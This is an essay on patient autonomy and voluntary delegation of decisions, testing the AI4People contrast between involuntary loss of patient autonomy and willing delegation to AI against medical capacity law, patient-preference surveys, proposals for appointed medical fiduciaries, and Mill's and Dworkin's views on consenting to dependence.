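# Patient autonomy and the voluntary delegation of decisions to AI

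## How is autonomy in AI ethics said to differ from patient autonomy?

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values. In the second half of the twentieth century it became a working rule in medicine: patients who are able to decide may accept or refuse treatment, and a doctor who thinks they are wrong may argue but may not overrule them. In the late 2010s, writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted this rule but found that it did not fit their subject exactly. Medical ethicists worry about people losing control of a decision against their will, whereas people who let software pick their route, their investments or the wording of an email give some control away, apparently by choice.

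*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two by whether people give up autonomy willingly. The paper came from a European initiative to lay foundations for what its members called a good AI society, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its committee of twelve experts. In medicine, autonomy is the idea that individuals have a right to decide about the treatment they receive. According to the paper, this principle suffers most often when patients lack the mental capacity to decide in their own best interests, and "autonomy is thus surrendered involuntarily". The paper argues that AI makes things more complicated, because when we adopt it we "*willingly* cede some of our decision-making power to machines" (italics in the original).

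Floridi and colleagues conclude that when people willingly transfer decisions to AI, respecting autonomy means striking a balance between the power people retain and the power they delegate, rather than keeping every decision in human hands. To delegate is to authorise another person or a machine to make or carry out a decision on one's behalf. Under their model, called meta-autonomy or "decide-to-delegate", people should always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, and cede the others when reasons such as efficacy outweigh the loss of control. Any delegation should also remain overridable in principle. In their example, a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

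The committee drew on a comparison of six earlier sets of AI principles, four of which mention autonomy explicitly. The Asilomar Principles, which grew out of a 2017 conference, come closest to meta-autonomy, since they hold that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A committee of the British House of Lords took a much narrower position, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. On which decisions people should keep, Floridi and colleagues say only that human choice needs protection "at least for significant decisions". One of their twenty recommendations is that societies should determine, with public participation, which decisions not to delegate at all.

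Cowls and Floridi had already used the two sentences about patients in a draft, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*. A year after AI4People, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) dropped them but kept the claim that users of AI willingly cede power. It also dropped the phrase about significant decisions and the "always" in the statement of meta-autonomy. It added a warning that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy, and a caveat that the principles of bioethics "do not offer a perfect translation" when carried over to AI. Floridi and Cowls give no reason for cutting the sentences on patients, and they may have been trimming the text rather than changing their minds. Still, the later version no longer rests on a claim about medicine that needs a good deal of qualification.

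### The medical ideas behind the comparison

Bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences, commonly works with four principles: beneficence (the duty to do good), non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), autonomy (who decides) and justice (the fair distribution of resources, such as a scarce new treatment). Floridi and colleagues found that most of the 47 principles in the six documents they reviewed fitted under these four. They added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. They considered bioethics the natural source to borrow from because, like the ethics of digital technology, it has to deal with new kinds of agents and new kinds of people affected by them.

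In a hospital, the principle of autonomy mostly takes the form of informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the phrase is shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and "decisionally-capacitated", which means that the patient adequately understands the treatment, authorises it voluntarily and is capable of making the decision. If a capable adult has not given such consent, a substantial intervention in her body is impermissible (barring severe danger to third parties), even if it would help her, her physicians recommend it and she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The reason for respecting her refusal cannot be to protect her health, since refusing may kill her. Since the 1970s the usual explanation has been that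 she has authority over her own life, although philosophers also defend informed consent as a guard against abuse, a support for public trust in doctors, or a consequence of people's ownership of their bodies.

The condition that matters most for the AI4People contrast is capacity, the mental ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. English law defines it in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of the following:

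- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision, by any means.

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. Someone who understands it only when a nurse explains it in simple words or with pictures still counts as understanding it, and someone who remembers it only briefly may still be able to decide. Nobody may infer incapacity from a person's age or appearance alone.

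American hospitals mostly use a similar set of four abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed in 1988. According to Appel's *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (2024), the patient must communicate a stable choice, understand the information, appreciate how it applies to his own case, and reason with it logically. Of these, only appreciation has no separate entry in the English list. Appel gives the example of a patient who agrees that antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia but thinks he can do without them because a magical force field protects him. This patient understands the treatment but cannot apply the facts to himself.

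Under both systems, capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so "patients who lack capacity" are not a fixed group. The mental health charity Mind, in *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, gives the example of people who can make simpler choices but lack capacity for a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home. Capacity also comes and goes with fatigue, medication or bad news, which is why Appelbaum and Grisso advised doctors to repeat the assessment and try to restore capacity before taking the decision away. Doctors may not exploit these changes. Appel considers a patient who refuses emergency dialysis while he has capacity. Waste products will soon build up in his blood and make him confused, but the nephrologist may not ethically wait for the confusion and then start treatment on the ground that he can no longer object.

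Commentators disagree about whether capacity should also depend on what the patient chooses. An American presidential commission held in 1982 that it does not depend on "the decision reached". The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought that the standard should rise with the expected harm, so that a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving appendectomy but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair replied, in a passage Appel quotes with approval, that a dangerous choice gives doctors a stronger reason to check the patient's capacity, which is different from requiring more capacity. The practical risk of Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale is that a patient who disagrees with the doctor has to pass a harder test than one who agrees.

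Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack decision-making capacity when key medical decisions arise, as do about 40–45% of psychiatric inpatients. They rely on earlier reviews. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 35 studies from psychiatric settings and 23 from medical settings, and found that 45% of psychiatric patients and 34% of medical patients lacked capacity. They also noted that clinicians are likely to overestimate capacity, which would mean that many patients who lack it go unnoticed.

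The psychiatric figure is the less reliable of the two. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports an earlier review of 37 studies, with widely differing methods, in which the median share of psychiatric patients unable to make treatment decisions was 29%, and the middle half of the results ran from 22% to 44%. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* gives a much higher figure, 63.6%, but it covers only admissions with a documented assessment. Staff had documented one for only 14% of admissions with schizophrenia and 6.5% of those with depression or neurotic disorders. Presumably they assessed the patients they were already worried about. The share lacking capacity also varied by diagnosis, from 82% of assessed admissions with organic disorders (such as dementia) and developmental disorders to 29% of those with personality disorders.

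Incapacity is common enough in hospital to make the AI4People claim about patients sound reasonable, though on these estimates most medical inpatients, and quite possibly most psychiatric inpatients, can decide for themselves. The claim was that incapacity is what impairs patient autonomy "most often", so checking it would also require knowing how often other causes impair it.

### Ability, right and act

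Writers on bioethics use "autonomy" in so many ways that some philosophers doubt whether appeals to it prove anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, which aims to adapt medical ethics for computer scientists, distinguishes a patient's deserving autonomy, meaning the power to influence what happens to her, from her being able to exercise it. AI calls for a further distinction, because a person who delegates a decision may be able to make it without actually making it. "Autonomy" may then refer to the ability to decide, which is roughly what capacity tests measure; to the right to decide, which is a claim on other people; or to the act of deciding.

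Suppose a man with severe pneumonia is delirious, and his doctors need to know whether to put him on a ventilator. He cannot retain their explanation long enough to compare the options, so he lacks the ability to make this decision and cannot perform the act of making it. His right, however, still limits what the doctors may do. Authority to consent passes to instructions he wrote earlier or to someone who speaks for him, under standards meant to follow his wishes or, failing those, his interests. Once the delirium clears, he regains authority over the decisions that remain.

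A woman whose train home is cancelled might tell an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a user's goal with limited supervision, to find and book another way back. She still has the ability to choose for herself, because she understands timetables and fares. She also keeps the right to choose, because nobody else may arrange her travel without her permission and she can cancel the instruction. She has handed over the act of choosing between the 18:40 and the night bus, but she made the decision to delegate herself, and meta-autonomy is supposed to protect that decision.

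By these distinctions, the AI4People passage changes subject twice. It introduces autonomy as a right. It then says that incapable patients surrender autonomy, though they have lost an ability, and "surrender" is an odd verb for a loss caused by an infection. When it turns to AI, it says that people cede decision-making power, which in an ordinary case like the cancelled train amounts to the act of deciding. The contrast between involuntary and willing is real, but the patient loses the ability to decide, while the AI user gives up the act. A person can lose either one or both.

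Delegation may therefore leave ability and right intact, but it need not. Someone who agrees to an arrangement she cannot end gives away part of her right along with the act, and the demand that delegation stay overridable is best understood as a ban on such arrangements. The demand does less to protect ability, since an override switch is of little use to a pilot who has forgotten how to land. Floridi and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that loss of skill in aviation and medical diagnosis could create dangerous vulnerabilities if the AI malfunctions.

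A person can also keep the right to decide when he fails to decide well. Suppose a capable man refuses a safe, urgent operation that would spare him a moderate disability because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so by the usual account it is not an autonomous decision. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that current medical practice forbids the surgeon to restrain him and operate. It credits one explanation to the philosopher David Enoch, which is that "autonomy" in such cases means a domain where a person has the final say even when he uses it badly. That seems right, and it is another reason to specify whether "autonomy" means the ability or the right.

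Burton and colleagues present a case in which the patient is also the technology user. Joe has a pacemaker and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. Some years ago he asked his doctors not to resuscitate him. He now has early dementia. After being told that restarting his heart would be painful and would probably have to be done repeatedly, he asks for the defibrillator to be switched off at his next visit, then goes home and changes his mind. Neither his wife nor his doctor is sure that he understood what he was told. The case raises the familiar medical questions of whether Joe is capable of this decision and how much weight his earlier wishes should carry. Because of the device, someone must also settle whether the defibrillator, a control system or a human monitor decides not to restart his heart, and Joe needs a way to change his instructions once they are in the machine.

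If Joe accepted the implant while capable, he willingly let a device act for him, and he may be involuntarily losing the ability to reconsider. The AI4People contrast does not account for that sequence. Healthy people also have lapses of ability, and Burton and colleagues give the examples of typing an email while drunk and publishing a post in a rage. They propose the term decisional-executive capacity for being fit both to make a decision and to carry it out in a way one will be happy with later. A patient's request for treatment goes through a professional, but usually nobody can intervene when a person acts at a keyboard. Nobody checks whether she is in a fit state to hand over a decision either.

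### Involuntary losses that have nothing to do with incapacity

Patients of sound mind can lose control of decisions too, and historically this complaint gave patient autonomy its place in medicine. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that nearly 90% of the American physicians he surveyed often or always kept cancer diagnoses from their patients. Relatives sometimes knew and helped the doctor decide. Appel, who recounts the survey, adds that many patients accepted the practice and that there was often no effective treatment to choose. But a dying patient may want to retire or write a will, and can't consider those choices properly without being told the diagnosis. By 1979 an identical survey found that nearly all American physicians disclosed it. Doctors had changed their conduct over those eighteen years, while patients had been able to decide all along.

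A doctor can deceive a patient without lying, by withholding facts or announcing a grim prognosis in obscure Latin. Most philosophers define coercion as threatening someone with a serious loss, relative to what she has or ought to have, if she refuses. Medical practice is stricter, and tends to treat consent as invalid even when the threat is of slight pain. Unspoken threats are also a concern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor invites her own patient to join a study she is running, and he agrees because he fears that his care will suffer if he declines. If his fear is well founded, his consent is usually considered invalid, even though he is fully capable of deciding.

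Poor information can undermine a decision even when everyone behaves well. Many people who join clinical trials don't understand that they might receive a placebo, or that the purpose of a trial is to gain knowledge rather than to treat them, so they overestimate how much they might benefit. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Philosophers disagree about whether such consent is valid. Some hold that participants need only a fair chance to understand, while others require actual understanding. On either view, participants may control much less than they think.

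Assessors also wrongly find some capable patients incapable. Appel reports several studies in which evaluators using the four American abilities often disagreed. He also cites a study at a large New York hospital where staff requested far more unnecessary capacity consultations for Black and Hispanic patients than for white and Asian patients. Critics add that the American test favors people who can explain themselves, although many patients know what they want but cannot say why. A patient who fails for such a reason is kept from deciding even though he still has the ability, and hospital records do not distinguish him from the delirious man with pneumonia.

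All these routes have counterparts in AI. AI4People says that we "willingly" cede power when we adopt AI, but informed consent in medicine requires understanding and capacity as well as willingness. (Later in the paper, Floridi and colleagues do say that a decision about who should decide must rest on knowledge of how the AI would act.) Some people affected by AI never ceded anything. AI4People mentions automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness, and it is hard to see how a prisoner has adopted the system that scores him. If anyone delegated that decision, it was the parole board. The "we" who cede power may not be the people who live with the result. AI4People partly acknowledges this when it asks whether humanity is the patient or the doctor in its dealings with AI and answers that it depends on who "we" are.

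There is a wide middle ground between freely delegating decisions and not delegating them at all. Burton and colleagues mention the replies that Gmail suggests. Nobody has to click on them, but clicking is quicker than writing, and over time people may put less of their own voice into their emails. Floridi and colleagues worry about the same drift when they warn of "unplanned and unwelcome changes in human behaviours" as people adjust to the routines that make automation work. Nobody willingly agrees to an unplanned and unwelcome change, even if they freely chose every click that led to it.

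The 2018 contrast therefore compares a patient at his least able with a user who is assumed to be capable and, by implication, reasonably well informed. The differences between them may come as much from the choice of examples as from any difference between medicine and AI. The right comparison for the woman with the cancelled train is a patient who understands her options and could choose among them, but would rather her doctor chose.

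## Can a patient who is able to decide hand the decision to someone else?

Many patients who could make their own medical decisions would rather leave them to a doctor. Since the 1980s, American researchers have measured this by asking people whether they agree with the statement "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my ..." Arora and McHorney (2000), in *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, analysed replies from people with high blood pressure, diabetes, heart disease or depression who took part in a study from 1986 to 1990. After excluding everyone who answered "uncertain", they found that 69% of 2,197 patients agreed. Including the uncertain patients lowers the share to 62%.

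The share is lower among the general public. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson, Kao and colleagues, 2005) used a representative sample of 2,765 English-speaking American adults interviewed in 2002. They answered the General Social Survey's *docdecid* item, which had the same wording but offered six possible replies, none of them neutral. About half (52%) preferred to leave the final decision to their physician, but 96% wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion.

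Hospital patients in Chicago gave similar answers, with an even wider gap. Between 2003 and 2011, 21,754 patients on the general medical wards of the University of Chicago Medical Center answered a survey. Of these, 71.1% preferred to leave decisions to their doctor, while 96.3% wanted information about their illness and the treatment options. Many held the preference for leaving decisions to their doctor only mildly. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) covered 13,902 patients from the same hospital and found that nearly half of those who agreed that they preferred this had chosen "somewhat agree".

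The statement probably exaggerates how many people would give up a particular decision, because it covers medical care in general and doesn't mention deciding together. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, reports that most patients preferred a shared role. Patients chose a passive role more often when asked about decisions in general than when asked about a specific treatment.

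Other wordings also affect the answers. According to *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions*, 66% of people in England and 70% in Sweden wanted a health professional to decide about their treatment. But the alternative was to decide without relying on a professional, which would be hard for someone with a suspicious lump. *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England* (Steel, Zaninotto and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2016–17 in which about 6,000 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (making the final decision) to 10 (leaving all treatment decisions to the doctor). The average was 5.2, but answers covered the whole range, with about 17% choosing 0 or 1 and 11% choosing 10.

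The answers vary considerably with age and education. In Arora and McHorney's sample, the odds of wanting an active role were about three and a half times as high for college-educated patients as for those with less than twelve years of schooling. Older patients and men were more willing to defer, and Steel and colleagues found the same in England. The effect of illness is less consistent. Arora and McHorney found that patients with severe diabetes deferred more than those with mild high blood pressure, but patients with depression deferred less. In the English data, people with a cancer diagnosis tended to prefer making the decision themselves.

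All of these surveys found a substantial number of people who would hand over at least some decisions, though the number depends heavily on the question. Although these are only stated preferences, they show a common attitude among patients that the AI4People contrast leaves out.

### Wanting to know without wanting to choose

A patient may want to hear all the options even if she doesn't want to choose one. She may want to know what the next month will be like, whether to tell her employer, or whether the doctor seems to have thought about her case. She can learn these things without having to compare survival rates and take responsibility for the result.

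A survey of Chinese cancer patients distinguished three wishes that the American statement combines: to have information, to deliberate about the options, and to control the final decision. *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making* reports that 73.2% of the patients strongly wanted information and 73.8% strongly wanted to deliberate, but only 37.2% strongly wanted control. Of the 122 patients who strongly wanted control, 115 also wanted the other two. But at least 118 of the 240 patients who strongly wanted information did not strongly want to control the decision.

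*When attitudes and beliefs get in the way of shared decision‐making* reports an even larger gap. On scales from 0 to 100, patients' wish for information averaged 95.9 and their wish to take part in decisions averaged 44.8. The difference between these averages is better evidence than the correlation between the two wishes, which was close to zero (0.036). Almost all the patients scored near the maximum for information, and a measure that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the low correlation doesn't show that the wishes are unrelated.

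When a patient says "you decide", the doctor has no reason to assume that the patient also wants less information. Similarly, a patient may ask many questions and still not want to make the decision.

### Why patients defer, and when they only seem to

Surveys provide little information about patients' motives, but two interview studies from 2026 provide more. Roick, Heise and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 German patients with advanced cancer, most of them with lung tumours, for *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*. Few wanted to influence the choice of treatment. The others trusted their doctors' expertise, found the decision a burden, or kept their distance from it to cope with the threat to their lives. One patient said they weren't bothered by what they didn't know.

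The decision depended much more obviously on what the patient cared about in *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The 18 participants had bladder cancer and were facing removal of the bladder or had just undergone it. Surgeons can either build a replacement from a piece of bowel, which lets the patient urinate normally but risks incontinence, or divert the urine through the abdomen into a bag. A 50-year-old police officer dreaded the bag because he thought it would end his working life as he knew it. Another man expected to stop going to card games for fear of gossip.

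Many of these patients nonetheless left the choice to others. They found the information too complicated and feared regretting a wrong decision. Some had travelled to the hospital for its reputation and relied on its doctors. Others relied on their adult children, who understood the explanations better and would care for them at home. One man said he had entrusted the decision to his son, who thought it better to avoid the bag. He fully delegated the decision, since he chose who would make it and could explain why.

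A second man's account is harder to classify. The doctor spoke first to his daughter, who told him what she had heard, agreed to the operation and signed the consent form. He may have asked her to do this, or he may have found that his family and the hospital had already arranged things this way and seen no reason to object.

Roick and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own patients. Some said that specialists had settled on a treatment plan at a weekly meeting before the patients heard of it, and one said that nobody had asked which treatment he or she wanted. The researchers warn that such patients may have delegated because doctors presented the treatment as already decided, or never explained why a patient's values should affect it. Patients who accept the only option they see have not delegated a decision. *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life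 preferences*, a review of research on older people with early-stage cancer, describes one study in which 78% of patients felt they had no choice of treatment.

In the review of 44 studies, the role patients thought they had played matched the one they preferred in 60% of cases on average. Where the two differed, patients generally wanted more say than they had. A hospital that assumed every quiet patient wanted to delegate would therefore often be wrong.

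People who want to leave decisions to their doctors don't seem to be less satisfied with their care. Ruhnke and colleagues found that 7.3% of the patients who definitely wanted to delegate were later dissatisfied with their care overall, compared with 14.2% of those who definitely did not. The patients had stated their preference soon after admission, so the treatment they then received probably didn't cause that preference. But the figures don't show that delegating makes people happier. Ruhnke and colleagues suspect that patients who want to take part expect more from their doctors, and some may have learned from an earlier bad experience to watch them closely.

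### Waiver and the law

When a capable patient tells her doctor "spare me the details" or "you choose", she gives up information, the decision, or both, which bioethicists call a waiver. She can waive only the decision and still get the full explanation, or waive only the information and still have to decide, though any consent she then gives will be less informed than consent normally has to be.

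A waiver by itself leaves a gap. It releases the doctor from a duty to explain or to ask, but leaves open who should decide instead and on what basis. Delegation fills the gap by authorising a particular person. (Whether a person can give up a decision and remain autonomous is a separate philosophical question.)

Patients in England who have capacity can hand a decision to someone else only informally. In *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, Davies and Parker (2022) quote guidance in which the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, said that nobody else can decide for an adult who has capacity. If a patient asked the doctor to decide, the doctor was to explain that it was still important for the patient to understand the options and what the treatment would involve. Davies and Parker observe that the guidance did not forbid such deferral, but treated it as a problem to avoid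 if possible and manage if not.

The Mental Capacity Act makes a similar distinction. It lets adults make a lasting power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to decide for them. An attorney for health and welfare may make decisions only when the person lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes they do. An attorney for property and financial affairs may act as soon as the Office of the Public Guardian has registered the document, if the person who made it allows this. A woman with capacity can therefore authorise her brother to sell her house but not to consent to her hip operation.

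In practice, a patient can come close to handing over the decision by asking her surgeon what to do and agreeing to whatever he recommends. Legally the decision is still hers, even if she has given it no thought. Davies and Parker see three problems with this arrangement. She may be mistaken about who has the final say. The surgeon may also misread her. If he has described two operations and said which he prefers, "you choose" could mean that she accepts his preference or that she wants him to take over. Finally, because nobody offers to take the decision from her, she has to ask, which an intimidated patient may not dare to do.

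### The appointed fiduciary

Davies and Parker propose that a capable patient should be able to formally transfer a medical decision to a doctor. The patient would appoint the doctor as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's interests, as a trustee does. Davies and Parker expect this to suit a minority of patients, who have the capacity to decide but find the decision too much for them.

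Suppose a man with bladder cancer has heard the options and is overwhelmed. Under the proposal, he decides by default, but his doctor asks whether he would like her to make this decision for him. If he says yes, he transfers authority to her in a formal, legal step. The transfer covers only the choice of operation, so he still decides whether to take sleeping pills or go home early. A senior colleague, an ethics board or a friend could check the transfer before it takes effect.

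The doctor then has to find out what matters to the patient. If his case is like the police officer's, she needs to know about his job before she recommends a bag. Normally a doctor explains the medical reasons so that the patient can weigh them, but here the patient does much of the explaining. She decides what would be best for him, with as much input as he wants to give, and might have to record her reasons, both clinical and personal. He can end her authority at any stage. Afterwards the hospital might examine the case in its regular reviews of complications and deaths. Davies and Parker admit that this would be too late to protect that patient, but think it would discourage doctors from taking on the role rashly.

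They call this split decision-making, as distinct from the shared decision-making that British health authorities recommend, in which doctor and patient work through the choice together and the patient makes the final decision. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that doctors should go further and debate with patients which option is best, while still leaving them to decide. Davies and Parker have some sympathy with this, but a patient who arrives with a clear idea of what he wants may find the decision harder once his doctor has challenged his values. A longer discussion also gives no relief to a patient who dreads making the final decision.

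They answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing two kinds of control. A patient has active control if he makes each decision himself with the doctor's advice, and conditional control if he lets the doctor decide but can withdraw her authority. Under old-fashioned paternalism, he would have neither kind of control.

The value of conditional control depends on the treatment. Someone having several rounds of chemotherapy can change his mind between rounds. The man with bladder cancer can change his mind only until the anaesthetic takes effect, and the surgeon cannot put back what she removes. A patient also needs to know enough to recognise when he should intervene. One of the German patients was prepared to continue chemotherapy only if it had an 80% chance of working, and a patient can't apply a condition like that without being told the odds. Davies and Parker accept that the power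 to take back control may require a minimum of information, but they leave open whether doctors should insist on it. This seems a serious omission, because a patient who has waived all information as well as the decision can make little use of his right to take the decision back.

They also waver on how much authority the patient hands over. They describe the doctor as taking over the decision, yet in reply to one critic they make her responsibility conditional on the patient accepting her recommendations. If he must accept each one, the arrangement is close to ordinary consent with a very trusting patient. It differs more clearly if she may proceed unless he objects, since his silence then counts as permission. That version would relieve him of more of the burden of deciding, but would also be easier to abuse.

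### Burden, pressure and bias

Davies and Parker argue that delegating relieves the patient, even though he chose the fiduciary and can dismiss her at any time, because he has fewer and less painful decisions to make. He no longer has to weigh every risk while in pain and worried about his job. If the operation goes badly, nobody could reasonably accuse him of acting irresponsibly, since he relied in good faith on a qualified expert. This argument is convincing about the work of deciding but less so about regret. The Chinese patients feared regretting a wrong choice, and people can regret trusting a surgeon even when nobody blames them for it.

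The more worrying objection is that a doctor who is short of time, or sure that she knows best, might pressure a frightened patient into signing over a decision he would have preferred to keep. Davies and Parker concede that such a transfer would not be genuinely autonomous, so they propose that someone other than the doctor and patient approve it. They allow a friend or relative to do this, but the Chinese interviews suggest some caution. A daughter who already speaks to the doctor on her father's behalf is not an independent witness to what he wants. Too thorough a check would also defeat the purpose of delegating, because a man who cannot face choosing an operation is unlikely to want to appear before an ethics board.

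Bias makes pressure more dangerous. Davies and Parker cite evidence that some doctors make worse decisions for patients because of the patients' race, sex, age, disability or mental illness. They reply that the appointed fiduciary model would not create these biases and that health services have to tackle them anyway, but they admit that it could worsen their effects. They accept that this might be a decisive objection to introducing the model now, though not later. The surveys make the objection stronger than Davies and Parker acknowledge. Older and less educated people are among the most willing to leave decisions to doctors, and Levinson and colleagues found the same of African-American and Hispanic respondents. Unless hospitals took precautions, some of the patients most exposed to biased judgement would also be the most likely to hand over their decisions.

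Delegation would also burden doctors with responsibility and perhaps legal liability. Davies and Parker point out that doctors already make decisions for patients who lack capacity and can share the responsibility with colleagues. Written reasons and outside approval would also protect them, and a patient who had appointed a fiduciary could not sue merely because he disliked the outcome.

### Do patients have a duty to decide?

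On some philosophical views, a patient who delegates falls short as an autonomous person even when nobody has pressured him, although he wrongs nobody else. Robert Paul Wolff argued that autonomous people are obliged not to do things just because an authority tells them to. He was writing about the state, but Davies and Parker consider what his argument would imply for medicine, which is that a patient may take expert advice but fails in a duty if he lets the expert decide. They also discuss Madder, who holds that people remain distinct individuals by taking responsibility for the decisions that shape their lives.

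Myfanwy Davies and Glyn Elwyn take the opposite position, which they call optional autonomy. They think doctors should find out how large a part each patient wants to play and support him in playing it. Ben Davies and Parker agree that deciding is optional, but worry about how doctors would find out what a patient wants. A patient who says little may be content to defer, or may be nervous and need help speaking up. They therefore want the patient to keep the decision unless he explicitly gives it away in answer to a clear question.

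They argue, against Wolff and Madder, that a duty to think for oneself is least plausible where a decision mainly affects oneself. They would worry about a competent person who deferred all or most important decisions, but not about one who deferred a few. They also reject the suggestion, which they draw from the philosopher Tim Scanlon, that a person who declines to choose where others normally would is seen as incompetent or inferior. For example, someone who can't face a restaurant menu may ask a friend to order for her without anyone thinking less of her. The example is a bit weak for this purpose, because ordering a meal lacks the lasting consequences that a medical decision can have.

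Their comparison with lawyers and financial managers is better. People routinely authorise others to handle matters that could ruin them, and few would say that doing so breaches a duty to oneself. English law allows this for money but not for medical treatment. One reason to treat the two differently is that a court can order a dishonest attorney to repay what he took, but it can't restore a bladder that has been removed. That justifies stricter safeguards for medical delegation, and perhaps a ban on delegating some irreversible decisions, but it doesn't show that every capable patient has a duty to choose.

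Roick and colleagues propose a more modest requirement that either side could accept. Doctors should explain why a patient's preferences matter to the decision before asking whether the patient wants to take part, and then respect an informed wish to delegate. A doctor would tell the man with bladder cancer that medical knowledge alone cannot settle whether he should live with a bag or risk incontinence. He might then choose for himself after all. If he still preferred to leave the decision to his doctor, he would at least know what he was asking her to judge.

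## When does giving up a decision preserve a person's autonomy?

Suppose the man with bladder cancer hears why his own preferences matter and still asks his doctor to choose. He has delegated knowingly and freely, but philosophers disagree about whether he is still governing his own life or has stopped governing part of it. They mostly argue about this using more extreme examples than his, and three cases show how their views differ.

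A patient with a hernia agrees to an operation and leaves the surgeon to choose between keyhole and open surgery. A monk vows obedience to his abbot, who then decides where he lives and what work he does. A man sells himself into slavery for life, with no way out, to pay off his family's debts. If all three understand what they are agreeing to and nobody has pressured them, they all cede power willingly in the sense used in AI4People. Anyone who objects to the slave's bargain but not to the patient's decision therefore needs a criterion other than willingness to distinguish them.

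### Mill and the slavery contract

John Stuart Mill thought that people should be free to run their own lives as long as they don't harm others, which makes voluntary slavery an awkward case for him. In *On Liberty* (1859), he observed that a contract to become a slave would be void in most civilised countries, and he agreed that it should be. He thought people should be left alone because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable, and because he usually serves his own good best by pursuing it in his own way. Mill concludes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act and so "defeats, in his own case, the very purpose" of letting him decide.

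If a man stays in a job he could leave, his staying is a sign that he finds it tolerable, and this normally justifies not interfering. If he has sold himself into slavery, his staying doesn't show this, because he can't leave. Ten years after the sale, an observer knows only that he thought it acceptable on the day he signed.

Mill admits that these reasons apply well beyond slavery, but he thinks the necessities of life continually require people to accept particular limits on their freedom. The hernia patient accepts such a limit for about an hour. He can't undo the incision, but he still has the rest of his liberty when he wakes up. Mill objects to a person giving up the use of liberty altogether, which is different from using it to make an irreversible choice.

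The monk falls somewhere between the patient and the slave. The Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt held that engagements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill largely accepted this as a view about the law. He doubted that people should ever be denied all freedom to withdraw from an engagement, unless it concerned money or money's worth. But he thought Humboldt had oversimplified the question, because someone who encourages others to build their plans around his promise acquires moral obligations to them. On this reasoning, the law should let the monk leave the monastery, but he should first think hard about the brothers who depend on him.

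Bioethicists sometimes attribute a much stricter view to Mill. In Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues' *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* (2014), the "Millian" account of autonomy requires patients to control their own treatment and does not allow them to live obediently, ignore information or let others decide. The slavery passage doesn't support anything so demanding. Later in the same chapter, Mill does argue that people should often manage their own affairs even if officials would do it better, because it exercises their judgement. That is a reason to make many decisions over a lifetime, but it gives a patient little reason to make a particular one, such as how to have a hernia repaired. Hammami and colleagues also note that a public policy based on the strict account would fail to respect people who prefer not to decide.

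### Choosing to be dependent

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin held that a person can autonomously choose dependence. On his account, autonomy depends on how a person relates to her desires, whatever they are for. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) sets out his two conditions. The first, authenticity, requires that the person identify with her beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically. The second, procedural independence, requires that nothing has influenced her in a way that makes this identification "in some way alien to the individual". Someone who became a monk under hypnosis would presumably fail the second condition, however devout he felt.

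Philosophers call an account of this kind procedural, because it sets no limits on what an autonomous person may want. If the monk has reflected for years and wants to be someone who obeys, he expresses his values by obeying. The hernia patient easily meets the account's conditions too, as does a slave who has thought about servitude and sincerely embraces it. Hammami and colleagues acknowledge that a procedural account allows "reflective but unconditional obedience". Someone who accepts the account and still wants to ban slavery contracts has to appeal to something other than autonomy, such as the slave's welfare or the equality of citizens.

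The man who sells himself to clear his family's debts is a less clear case than the willing slave. He may endorse the sale but not the life that follows, or endorse that life at first and come to hate it. Dworkin's account allows for this change because it treats autonomy as a feature of a person rather than of single acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Sincerely endorsing the sale on the day it happens doesn't settle whether the man is autonomous ten years later. For the same reason, leaving one decision to a surgeon hardly affects whether a patient is an autonomous person.

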